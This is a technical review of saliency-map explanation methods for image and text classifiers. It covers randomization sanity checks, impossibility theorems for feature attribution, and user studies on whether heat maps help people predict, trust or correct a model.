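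*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found the same insensitivity to later layers in a family of methods that replace the gradient with a different rule. One such method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the class score among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels. A popular version that counts only positive contributions, applied to VGG-16, produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph.

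The cause is different from the one in Guided Backpropagation. Each layer of this version multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices sends every starting point in the same direction. A small example shows how fast this can go:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}$$

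If the columns of $A$ stand for two classes, applying $A$ once gives the scores (2, 1) for one class and (1, 2) for the other. Applying it three times gives (14, 13) and (13, 14), and the two maps look nearly the same once scaled for display. The plain gradient does not have this problem because its matrices contain negative entries.

Of the modified backpropagation rules that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT produced maps that depended on the later layers. DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference input instead of gradients, and it lets positive and negative contributions affect one another at each layer. When the researchers propagated the two kinds of contribution separately, DeepLIFT's maps also stopped depending on the later layers.

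## What the randomization test can and cannot show

The parameter randomization test assumes that destroying what a network has learned should change its saliency maps. Few critics dispute this, but they argue that the test is a poor way to rank methods because a map can legitimately stay similar, and can also change for bad reasons.

### When a random network's map is also right

When an image shows only a handwritten digit on a black background, a saliency map that highlights the digit is right for a trained network. A faithful map of a random network might highlight the digit too, because the network has nothing else to respond to. Yona and Greenfeld make this argument in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and think something similar could happen on ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centered object.

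They describe the problem as confounding. The task determines the weights that training produces, but it also determines the images on which researchers compare the maps, and the maps may be similar only because of the images. Their remedy is to compare maps across several tasks $t$ in which the same image $x$ could appear:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the map of image $x$ for model $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case that uses only natural tasks. If the difference is large for some other task, the method does respond to the model.

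Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew which part of the image mattered. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. Guided Backpropagation's map of a whole digit looked clearly different for this network than for a random one. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the addition and a second to name the digit, both to 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. They also paired small ImageNet photographs so that only one of the two determined the label. For an espresso next to a baboon, the trained network's map covered the espresso, while a random network's map covered both.

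On all these tasks, Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. This refutes the idea that its maps never depend on the model, but Nie and colleagues had already found that the maps depend on the early layers. Yona and Greenfeld designed the tasks so that the early layers of a trained network would differ from those of a random one. They did not randomize the networks from the top down, so their results don't show whether the maps also depend on the later layers. The espresso result is the hardest to reconcile with earlier findings that Guided Backpropagation ignores the class, although a network trained to disregard baboons may learn to suppress them well before its last layer. The evidence also consists only of example maps that the reader has to judge by eye.

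Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either method, because both pass once researchers choose the tasks carefully.

### What survives randomization from the top

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomization test disagrees with another common evaluation, the occlusion test, which hides the regions that a map scores highest and measures how much the network's prediction drops. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three standard networks, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the randomization test, Guided Backpropagation had done worse than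 all three. Several of the researchers had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their explanation of the disagreement can be checked independently.

Cascading randomization starts at the top, so the lower layers stay intact until the end. Partway through, the network is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ is the randomized upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of lake, the output cannot respond to it either, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues kept the layers of VGG-16 up to the twelfth and randomized the rest with five different seeds. The relevance maps still highlighted the outline of a fish but not lake surfaces, skin or grass.

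Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose that a neuron in the first randomized layer receives a set $X_L$ of large activations and a set $X_S$ of small ones, and that every large activation is at least $K$ times every small one. With random normal weights, the total contribution of each set is normally distributed around zero, and the ratio of two such totals follows a Cauchy distribution. If the large set contributes a positive amount, the probability that the small set contributes at least as much is at most

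$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}.$$

For sets of equal size and $K = 5$, this probability is about 6%. It rises to 35% if there are 100 small activations for every large one, so enough weak activations can together rival the total contribution of the large ones. For the average contribution per activation, the ratio under the square root is inverted, and the probability falls below 1%. The theorem covers a single neuron, and Binder and colleagues rely on experiments for whole networks.

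Some architectures preserve even more. In a residual network, or ResNet, skip connections copy a layer's input and add it to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of a 34-layer ResNet, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. The relevance maps hardly changed either, as they should with a faithful method when the prediction hardly changes.

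These arguments explain why maps should keep some resemblance to the originals. They don't answer the evidence that Guided Backpropagation draws nearly the same map for different classes, because that evidence comes from intact, trained networks. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the occlusion test also has flaws, since it feeds the network implausible images and its results vary with how one alters the images. They still prefer it in one respect, because it examines the trained model that people will use rather than a randomized one that nobody would deploy.

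### Noise as a way to pass

A method can also score well because its maps are noisy. SSIM, one of Adebayo and colleagues' similarity measures, multiplies two factors for each pair of patches $A$ and $B$ from the two maps. One factor compares the means of the patches and equals 1 when they are the same. The other is

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)},$$

where the constant $c$ prevents division by very small numbers. Suppose that the means are equal, both variances are 0.04 and $c$ is 0.0009. Two maps with a covariance of 0.03 score 0.75, while two unrelated maps, with a covariance of zero, score 0.01. Low similarity counts as success in the randomization test, so a method that printed fresh random noise every time would get a nearly perfect score. Binder and colleagues proved that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, zero covariance gives the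 lowest expected score. They extend the objection to several other similarity measures.

Gradients in deep ReLU networks look statistically like noise. The same network and image always give the same map, but a small change in the weights can scramble it. A low similarity score may therefore show that the map follows what the network has learned, or only that the map is fragile. This also puts methods with smoother maps at a disadvantage in comparisons.

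Binder and colleagues accept that changing the parameters should change the explanation. They recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also recommend comparing signed scores, as Sundararajan and Taly did for Integrated Gradients.

### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test with two revisions. Weber and a co-author, Lapuschkin, had also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues. Both revisions still require an explanation to depend on the model's parameters, and both have MPRT, short for model parameter randomization test, in their names.

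Smooth MPRT reduces noise by averaging maps over many slightly perturbed copies of an image before comparing the original and randomized networks. Noise that differs from copy to copy cancels out, so the comparison better reflects whether the explanation itself has changed. The procedure resembles SmoothGrad, but the averaging is part of the test and applies to every method being compared.

Efficient MPRT does not use a similarity measure. It randomizes the whole network at once and checks whether the map becomes more complex. Since no trained layers remain, preserved activations cannot affect the result. One way to measure complexity is to sort the map's scores into bins and compute the entropy of the histogram, which is low when most scores fall into one bin and high when they are spread out. With four bins, a map that has 90% of its scores in one bin and the rest spread evenly has an entropy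 of 0.63 bits, while a map with equal shares in all four has 2 bits. If the first map came from the trained network and the second from the random one, complexity would have more than tripled, and the saliency method would do well on the test.

Hedström and colleagues report that both changes made the test more reliable. However, Efficient MPRT assumes that a map of a random network should be more complex than a map of a trained one. Guided Backpropagation may satisfy this assumption even though its map hardly depends on the layers that choose the class. Nie and colleagues found that its map of a random VGG-16 shows more of the photograph than its map of the trained network, and the added detail could raise the complexity score.

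### Text models react more strongly, by some measures

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran cascading randomization on an Inception image classifier and on BERT, a language model further trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. They tested Integrated Gradients with and without its input multiplier, the difference between the input and the baseline. On images, the multiplier roughly doubled the SSIM between the maps before and after randomization. On text, the median similarity was close to zero with or without the multiplier.

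The difference comes partly from how people read the two kinds of map. BERT represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers that readers can't interpret, so researchers add up the scores over the list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, which removes most of the input's own pattern.

Part of the difference between images and text comes from how similarity was measured. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which accounts for sign, for text. When they used rank correlation for both, the typical value fell to about zero in each case. Their results support the claim that text maps look less like their originals after randomization, but not the stronger claim that text explanations depend more on what the model has learned.

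### The test in use in 2026

Researchers who apply these methods in other fields now run the test to check their own maps. In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognize crop diseases from photographs of leaves, with 99.4% accuracy over 38 classes. They then randomized the network's weights from the top layer down and computed the rank correlation between the maps from before and after for 40 images of apple leaves.

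| Part of the network randomized | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also blocks 14 to 17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also blocks 10 to 13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Also blocks 6 to 9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails, and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. The first conclusion is fair, because randomizing the layer that tells one disease from another barely changes the map. They were also right to become more cautious about their finding that the brightest point of a SmoothGrad map fell on diseased tissue in 62% of images, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM. Diseased spots have strong contrast, so a method that follows contrast would find them regardless of what the model had learned.

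The second half goes too far, because the correlation falls from 0.81 to 0.32 when the next few blocks are randomized, so the map depends heavily on what those blocks had learned. Binder and colleagues' analysis predicts this pattern for a smooth map of absolute values, because the strong activations below the randomized layers are still there. It is also unclear how much of the final 0.26 is due to the photographs, which all show a leaf on a plain background.

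Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) addressed this last uncertainty with a simple control in *GNN-VIEW*, which introduced a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models. They tested the tool's explanations on a weather model's forecasts for Hurricane Laura, which struck the United States in 2020. They randomized all the model's weights with five different seeds, then compared the random models' explanations with one another as well as with the trained model's. The random models have learned nothing, so any similarity between their explanations must come from the input, the architecture or the explanation method.

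With Integrated Gradients, the trained model's explanations were always less similar to the random models' explanations than those were to one another. Training had therefore moved the explanations away from what the input and architecture alone produce. The result held for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for the 50 with the largest errors, and gradient times input did about as well. Lucatelli and colleagues compared signed scores using ordinary correlation because most scores in their model are close to zero and would have inflated a rank correlation, as the black pixels did on MNIST.

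They also checked whether the highest-ranked inputs affected the forecast. They replaced inputs with their average values in the order Integrated Gradients ranked them, and compared the effect with replacing inputs at random or in order of size. Integrated Gradients identified the inputs that changed the forecast most, and input size did not explain this result. This is good evidence for Integrated Gradients in one weather model, but it is little evidence about photographs, where the outline of the object dominates the map.

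### Passing is necessary but not sufficient

A map that never changes with the weights carries no information about them, so a useful method must pass the randomization test. But it's easy to invent a useless method that also passes. For example, one could use all the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and display the output as a heat map. The map would always be the same for a given network and would change completely if a single weight changed, but it wouldn't show which pixels mattered.

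Real methods can also depend on the weights without highlighting the right place. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared the maps of 11 networks with masks in which people had marked infected lung tissue, collapsed lungs or pets. Pretraining a network on other images made its maps depend more on the learned weights, but did not consistently make them match the masks better. Some networks predicted well even though their maps barely overlapped the marked regions. But a mask only shows where people think the evidence is. If a network relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful map should highlight the label instead of the lung.

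A method can also score well on some measures of quality and poorly on others. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) introduced SplitLRP, which rewrites a trained network as the difference of two networks without negative weights and then applies layer-wise relevance propagation. On VGG-16, the brightest point of its map fell on the object in 87% of images, compared with 46% for a random map, and its maps were the most stable of the methods tested when the image changed slightly. But on a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures the effect on the prediction, it scored 0.151, below the random map's 0.203 (higher is better). A stable map that covers the object may still not identify the pixels the network relies on. Sixt and colleagues' result about products of matrices without negative entries is another reason to check how much such a map depends on the later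 layers.

The most direct way around these problems is to build a case where the answer is known. The experimenter plants a feature that determines the label, trains a network that can succeed only by using that feature, and checks whether the map highlights it. Yona and Greenfeld's experiments with added shapes and paired photographs work this way. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar used this idea to build SMERF, a synthetic benchmark that also controls how complex the network's reasoning is, and found significant limitations in existing methods. However, a method that correctly highlights a planted rectangle may still fail on a network with thousands of interacting features.

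Another check, on ordinary photographs, involves retraining. The experimenter removes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every image, trains a new network on the altered images, and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing pixels at random. Without retraining, accuracy might fall merely because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. The new network has been trained on such images, so a drop in its accuracy means that the missing pixels held information about the class. However, the maps explained the original network, and the new one may use different features. If the original relied on a dog's ears and the new one can recognize the dog by its tail, accuracy may hardly fall even though the maps were right.

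### What a theorem rules out

Such experiments cannot rule out that a method works in untested cases. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for one popular family of methods, no way of reading the scores can reliably answer certain basic questions about a model. The family includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which assigns credit to features using Shapley values from game theory.

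The theorem covers methods with two properties. The first is completeness, which here means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. The second is linearity, which requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

The questions concern the model's behavior near the input, such as whether the output rises, falls or stays the same when a feature increases slightly. The answers matter to a loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher credit score would help, and to a hospital that wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects its model's output.

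A model with a single input $t$ shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input be 1, and consider

$$f_1(t) = \max(0,\; t - 0.5), \qquad f_2(t) = \min(t,\; 1.5 - t).$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input, so by completeness every method in the family must give both a score of 0.5. But near the input, the first function rises with slope 1 and the second falls with slope −1, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether the function is rising or falling there. The same problem arises in models with many features because, by linearity, adding functions of the other features doesn't change this score.

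The general proof needs two assumptions. The first is that some interval around the feature's value extends beyond the neighborhood, and that the baseline puts some weight on the part of the interval outside the neighborhood. For images, a black baseline is usually far enough away. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any of the ways under comparison inside the neighborhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Bilodeau and colleagues then show that for any such behavior near the input and any score, some model in the class has both.

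They state the consequence in terms of a test between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises and that it falls. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favorable model. For any rule based on the scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

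A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule beats guessing in this worst case. The result also extends to groups of features.

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In one example, the model is $f(t) = at^2 - t$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the score at $t = 1$ is $0.4a - 1$, while the slope is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which is true of about 30% of the models. A negative score therefore does not guarantee that increasing the feature lowers the output, even for very simple models.

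Real networks gave similar results. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and found the correct answers by changing one feature at a time and running the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, and few people read a saliency map to learn what one pixel does, so the tabular results are more relevant in practice.

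The theorem does not cover the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they don't have both properties. For small enough changes, the gradient provably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. It can fail for larger changes, as in the saturated network for which Sundararajan and colleagues invented Integrated Gradients. The theorem also does not apply when the class of models is restricted enough. For linear models, all these methods recover the model's behavior exactly.

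Later accounts sometimes overstate the result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But Integrated Gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the problem is what a user can infer from the scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) fits that description better, with a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If two equally good models rely on two correlated features in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the pair unordered.

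Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then asking the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, one can try many values of it and see whether the output changes. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, then $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

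and never report an effect that isn't there. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials already give a 92% chance of detection. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features tested together. For ten pixels of a watermark, it takes roughly 20,000 trials to pass 90%, so the method suits a specific suspicion better than a search through a whole photograph.

### Interpretations that no experiment could refute

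Researchers can test a claim directly on a model only if the claim is specific enough to be wrong, and the claims they have drawn from saliency maps often were too vague. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2020) reviewed how researchers used the maps to explain deep reinforcement learning agents, which are networks that learn by trial and error to act in an environment such as a video game. It found that the explanations were often subjective and unfalsifiable. For example, a researcher can say that the agent is tracking the ball if the map highlights it, or that the agent has already predicted where the ball will go if the map does not.

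Atrey and colleagues proposed testing such interpretations by using them to predict what would happen if the game were changed, and then changing it. They tried this with three kinds of saliency map on Atari games and concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses about an agent than for explaining its behavior.

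## Whether saliency maps help people predict or correct a model

A faithful saliency map may still not help people, so researchers test maps by comparing how well people do a task with and without them. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and divided their tasks into two kinds. In AI-focused tasks, people answer questions about the model, such as which label it will give a photograph or whether it has a hidden flaw. In image-focused tasks, people judge the image itself, with the model's advice.

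Someone can be good at predicting a model's answers but bad at correcting them. For example, a person who knows that a model calls every dog in the snow a wolf can predict its answers for those pictures perfectly, even if they can't tell a husky from a wolf.

### What ratings leave out

Many studies only ask people how much they trust the model or how satisfied they are with its explanations, which doesn't show whether they can predict the model or improve on it. Trusting the model more helps when it is right but leads to more mistakes when it is wrong. People can also be satisfied with a saliency map that has nothing to do with the model.

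Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) demonstrated the second problem in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, where they asked people to guess ages from photographs of faces. One group saw randomly generated maps that highlighted spots near the border of the photograph instead of on the face. This group gave the explanations an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 for how understandable and reasonable they were, compared with 5.37 from a group that saw the model's real saliency maps.

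*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) found that people value explanations that hardly help them. Participants used one of four explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, and often could not tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Still, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. They rated their understanding of the method lower after learning how they had done.

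### Predicting what the network will do

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a VGG-16 network to detect 20 kinds of object. They then asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether it would detect a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of seven others. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar images with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, next to each example. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were making a prediction about.

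People who saw saliency maps predicted the network's output correctly in 60.7% of cases, compared with 55.1% for people who did not, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). Both groups did worse than they would have by always predicting that the network would report the animal. It did so in 10 of the 14 test photographs (71%), correctly in six and wrongly in four, and it missed the animal in the other four.

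The gain seems to have come from photographs that the network got wrong. Over all participants, accuracy was 79.4% for correct detections, 46.9% for false alarms and 36.7% for misses. In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues instead give 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses, which is consistent with counting only the participants who saw maps. If so, the maps raised accuracy on misses from about 30% to 44% and made almost no difference on images that the network got right. Improvement was needed on misses, but 44% is still worse than a coin flip. Participants expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in 43%. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare types of outcome.

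The maps had a stronger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features that the network was sensitive to, 84% of the features named by people with maps were things that a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% for people without maps. This could also mislead them, because a network may respond to the contrast or lighting of the whole photograph, which a map can't attribute to particular pixels. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps draw attention away from such properties.

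*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reported larger benefits in two of three tasks, in experiments with 1,150 people. Participants studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps, and went through this cycle three times. The maps had to be hidden during the test because a map can give away the answer. If an explanation method displayed the predicted label, participants could score perfectly without learning how the network works.

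In the first task, the network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by whether the background was snow or grass. It was wrong about half of the images, so people could not predict its answers just by recognizing the animals. In the second task, the network distinguished two families of plants by their leaves. Non-experts cannot tell these families apart by leaf shape. In the third task, an ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of its answers were wrong.

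Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of a group that saw no maps, and combined the three sessions into one score. A score above 1 means the maps helped, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant benefit.

| Type of map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
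| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and measures how much the model's score drops. The maps in the last row highlight whatever stands out in the photograph. They serve as a control for whether any heat map would make people pay more attention and do better, which it did not in these tasks.

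The husky result is strong evidence that saliency maps can help. By the third session, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the network correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. In the fox task, no method helped. The best method also varied by task. The plain gradient tied for last among the real methods on huskies but tied for first on leaves. Scores on the usual pixel-removal test of faithfulness did not predict which maps would help people. If anything, higher-scoring maps were slightly less useful.

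### Judging the image with the network's help

Chu and colleagues divided 1,058 participants in an age-guessing study into groups that received different kinds of help. The model was about as accurate as people were. Three groups saw maps, and all three saw the same model's predictions, so that the researchers could separate the quality of the maps from that of the model. One group saw Integrated Gradients maps of that model. Another saw maps of a second model, trained on photographs in which background brightness gave away the person's age, so its maps often highlighted the background. The third saw the random maps.

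| Help | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Prediction only | 8.4 |
| Prediction and a good map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and a map of the flawed model | 8.5 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 |

The predictions made people more accurate, but none of the maps made a significant difference beyond that. The study had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. A group that received the predictions from a cartoon robot called Pat, without any maps, also had an average error of 8.0 years.

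Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close participants' age guesses were to the model's predictions, and even random saliency maps did not significantly reduce it. Some participants noticed that these maps missed the face, but followed the predictions anyway because the ages seemed right.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special training to accept or reject a classifier's labels. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence in it. Some also saw a heat map made with either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region that is enough to produce a high score for the label. Others also saw a heat map from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group also saw the three training photographs with that label whose representations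 in the classifier were most similar to the test photograph's. The test images included some that the classifier labeled correctly, some that it labeled incorrectly, and adversarial images, which were altered to make it fail.

| Help besides the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
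| Heat map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the similar photographs than with Grad-CAM, and the heat maps made little difference. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the similar photographs than with the confidence score alone.

These averages include a much larger share of difficult and adversarial images than people would normally meet. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recalculated the results for unaltered photographs, weighting each level of difficulty by how often it normally occurs. On ImageNet, automatically accepting or rejecting labels based on a confidence threshold was 80.8% accurate. People who saw only the label and the classifier's confidence reached 84.8%, and people with heat maps reached up to 88.8%. But all three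 kinds of heat map, including the one made without the classifier, improved on the automatic rule by about six to eight points. At least part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than information about how the classifier works. Perhaps the maps direct attention to the main object.

On unaltered dog photographs, the automatic rule was right 81.1% of the time. People shown similar training photographs did slightly better, at 82.9%, and people shown heat maps did worse than the rule. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw similar photographs were right 77% of the time and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps 68%, but the groups are too small for this difference to be strong evidence.

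### Agreeing with wrong answers

Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong answers. Kim and colleagues measured it with a network that identifies bird species, which most people cannot do. They hid the species names, showed 50 participants one prediction at a time with its Grad-CAM map, and asked whether the prediction was right. Participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

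These figures show that people could barely tell the difference using the maps. The study had no group without maps, so it can't establish that the maps caused the misplaced belief. Because the species names were also hidden, such a group would have had no information to judge by.

Nguyen and colleagues' adversarial dog photographs provide better evidence of cause. The classifier had mislabeled all of them. People who saw only the confidence score were best at rejecting the wrong labels. Adding a heat map or similar photographs tended to make people agree with the classifier. The heat maps often covered a broad part of the dog's body without picking out a specific feature, and the similar photographs often showed an almost identical breed.

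In another experiment, Kim and colleagues showed people four Grad-CAM maps of the same bird, each for a different candidate species, and asked which map was for the correct species. Participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network had identified the bird correctly, but only 26.4% of the time when it had not, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When asked instead which species the network had chosen, participants were right 53.6% of the time even when the network was wrong. The maps helped people somewhat in identifying the network's choice but gave them almost no help in judging whether it was correct.

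### Cues that the user does not suspect

In the husky task, participants could discover the network's flaw because the snow or grass was in the images they studied. An engineer checking a new model may not have images that reveal its flaw. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, consider a model that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays but relies on a hospital's tag in the image. The tag is a spurious cue, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

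To create models with known flaws, the researchers planted cues in the training images of one class. For example, in a dataset for estimating bone age, they pasted a hospital tag onto the X-rays of the youngest children. They also used a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as cues. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to images from other classes made it predict the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

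Adebayo and colleagues' comparisons of the maps show two obstacles. First, a map of an X-ray without the tag cannot highlight the tag. A user who looks only at such images might see a map that differs somewhat from a normal network's, but would have no normal network to compare it with. Second, when the tag was present, the maps often highlighted it even for networks that ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare maps of normal networks with a map that highlights only the tag. The scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across methods and datasets, although faithful maps of normal networks should not have resembled that map.

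Guided Backpropagation was the best method at highlighting the tag in flawed networks, but also the most prone to highlighting it in networks that didn't use it. Its failure in the randomization tests makes this expected, since a method that highlights sharp edges will highlight a tag whether or not the network uses it. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants were warned that there might be spurious cues. Without saliency maps, unwarned participants gave both normal and flawed models a median score of 4. With SmoothGrad maps, their median stayed at 4 for normal models but fell to 3 for flawed ones. The maps made people somewhat warier of the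 flawed models, but not enough to reject them, and the warning did not lower the score any further.

The only group to reject the flawed models, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines. TCAV worked for visible cues, but someone first has to think of the cue and define it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue if the user knows which images and which class to inspect.

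*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing very different types of explanation on this task. However, the score may reflect differences too subtle for a person to notice, and someone who does notice one still has to work out what it means.

### When maps help, and why

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared saliency maps with no maps. Benefits appeared in 55.3% of these, null effects in 70.2% and harm in 29.8%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can have different results in different conditions. They don't reflect the size of an effect, so a study in which maps helped overall but did harm in one condition counts equally towards both. Müller deliberately included studies of any quality, and only 53% of them reported a statistical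 analysis of how people performed.

The results depended heavily on the task. Saliency maps helped most consistently when people had to detect a model's biases. They could also help people learn which features a model uses to distinguish similar categories, as in Colin and colleagues' leaf task. They did not help people understand why a model confuses two classes that look alike.

In image-focused tasks, Müller found no convincing evidence that maps help people classify everyday objects, and experts reading medical scans or sonar images usually gained nothing either. The main exception was teaching, where two studies used maps as feedback while people learned to tell similar categories apart, and the learners did better on a later test.

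Maps also tended to help people judge the model when its answer was wrong, but to help them judge the image only when the model's answer was right. In one medical study that Müller describes, maps improved diagnosis when the disease was present, but led physicians to find disease in normal images.

Müller's explanation is that a saliency map shows which parts of an image affect the model's output, but not which properties of those parts matter. Colin and colleagues had already proposed this to account for their fox results. In the husky task, the location is enough, because a map that highlights the snow instead of the animal reveals that the network relies on snow. With foxes, a map may highlight the ears of both species without showing whether the network responds to their length, shape or color.

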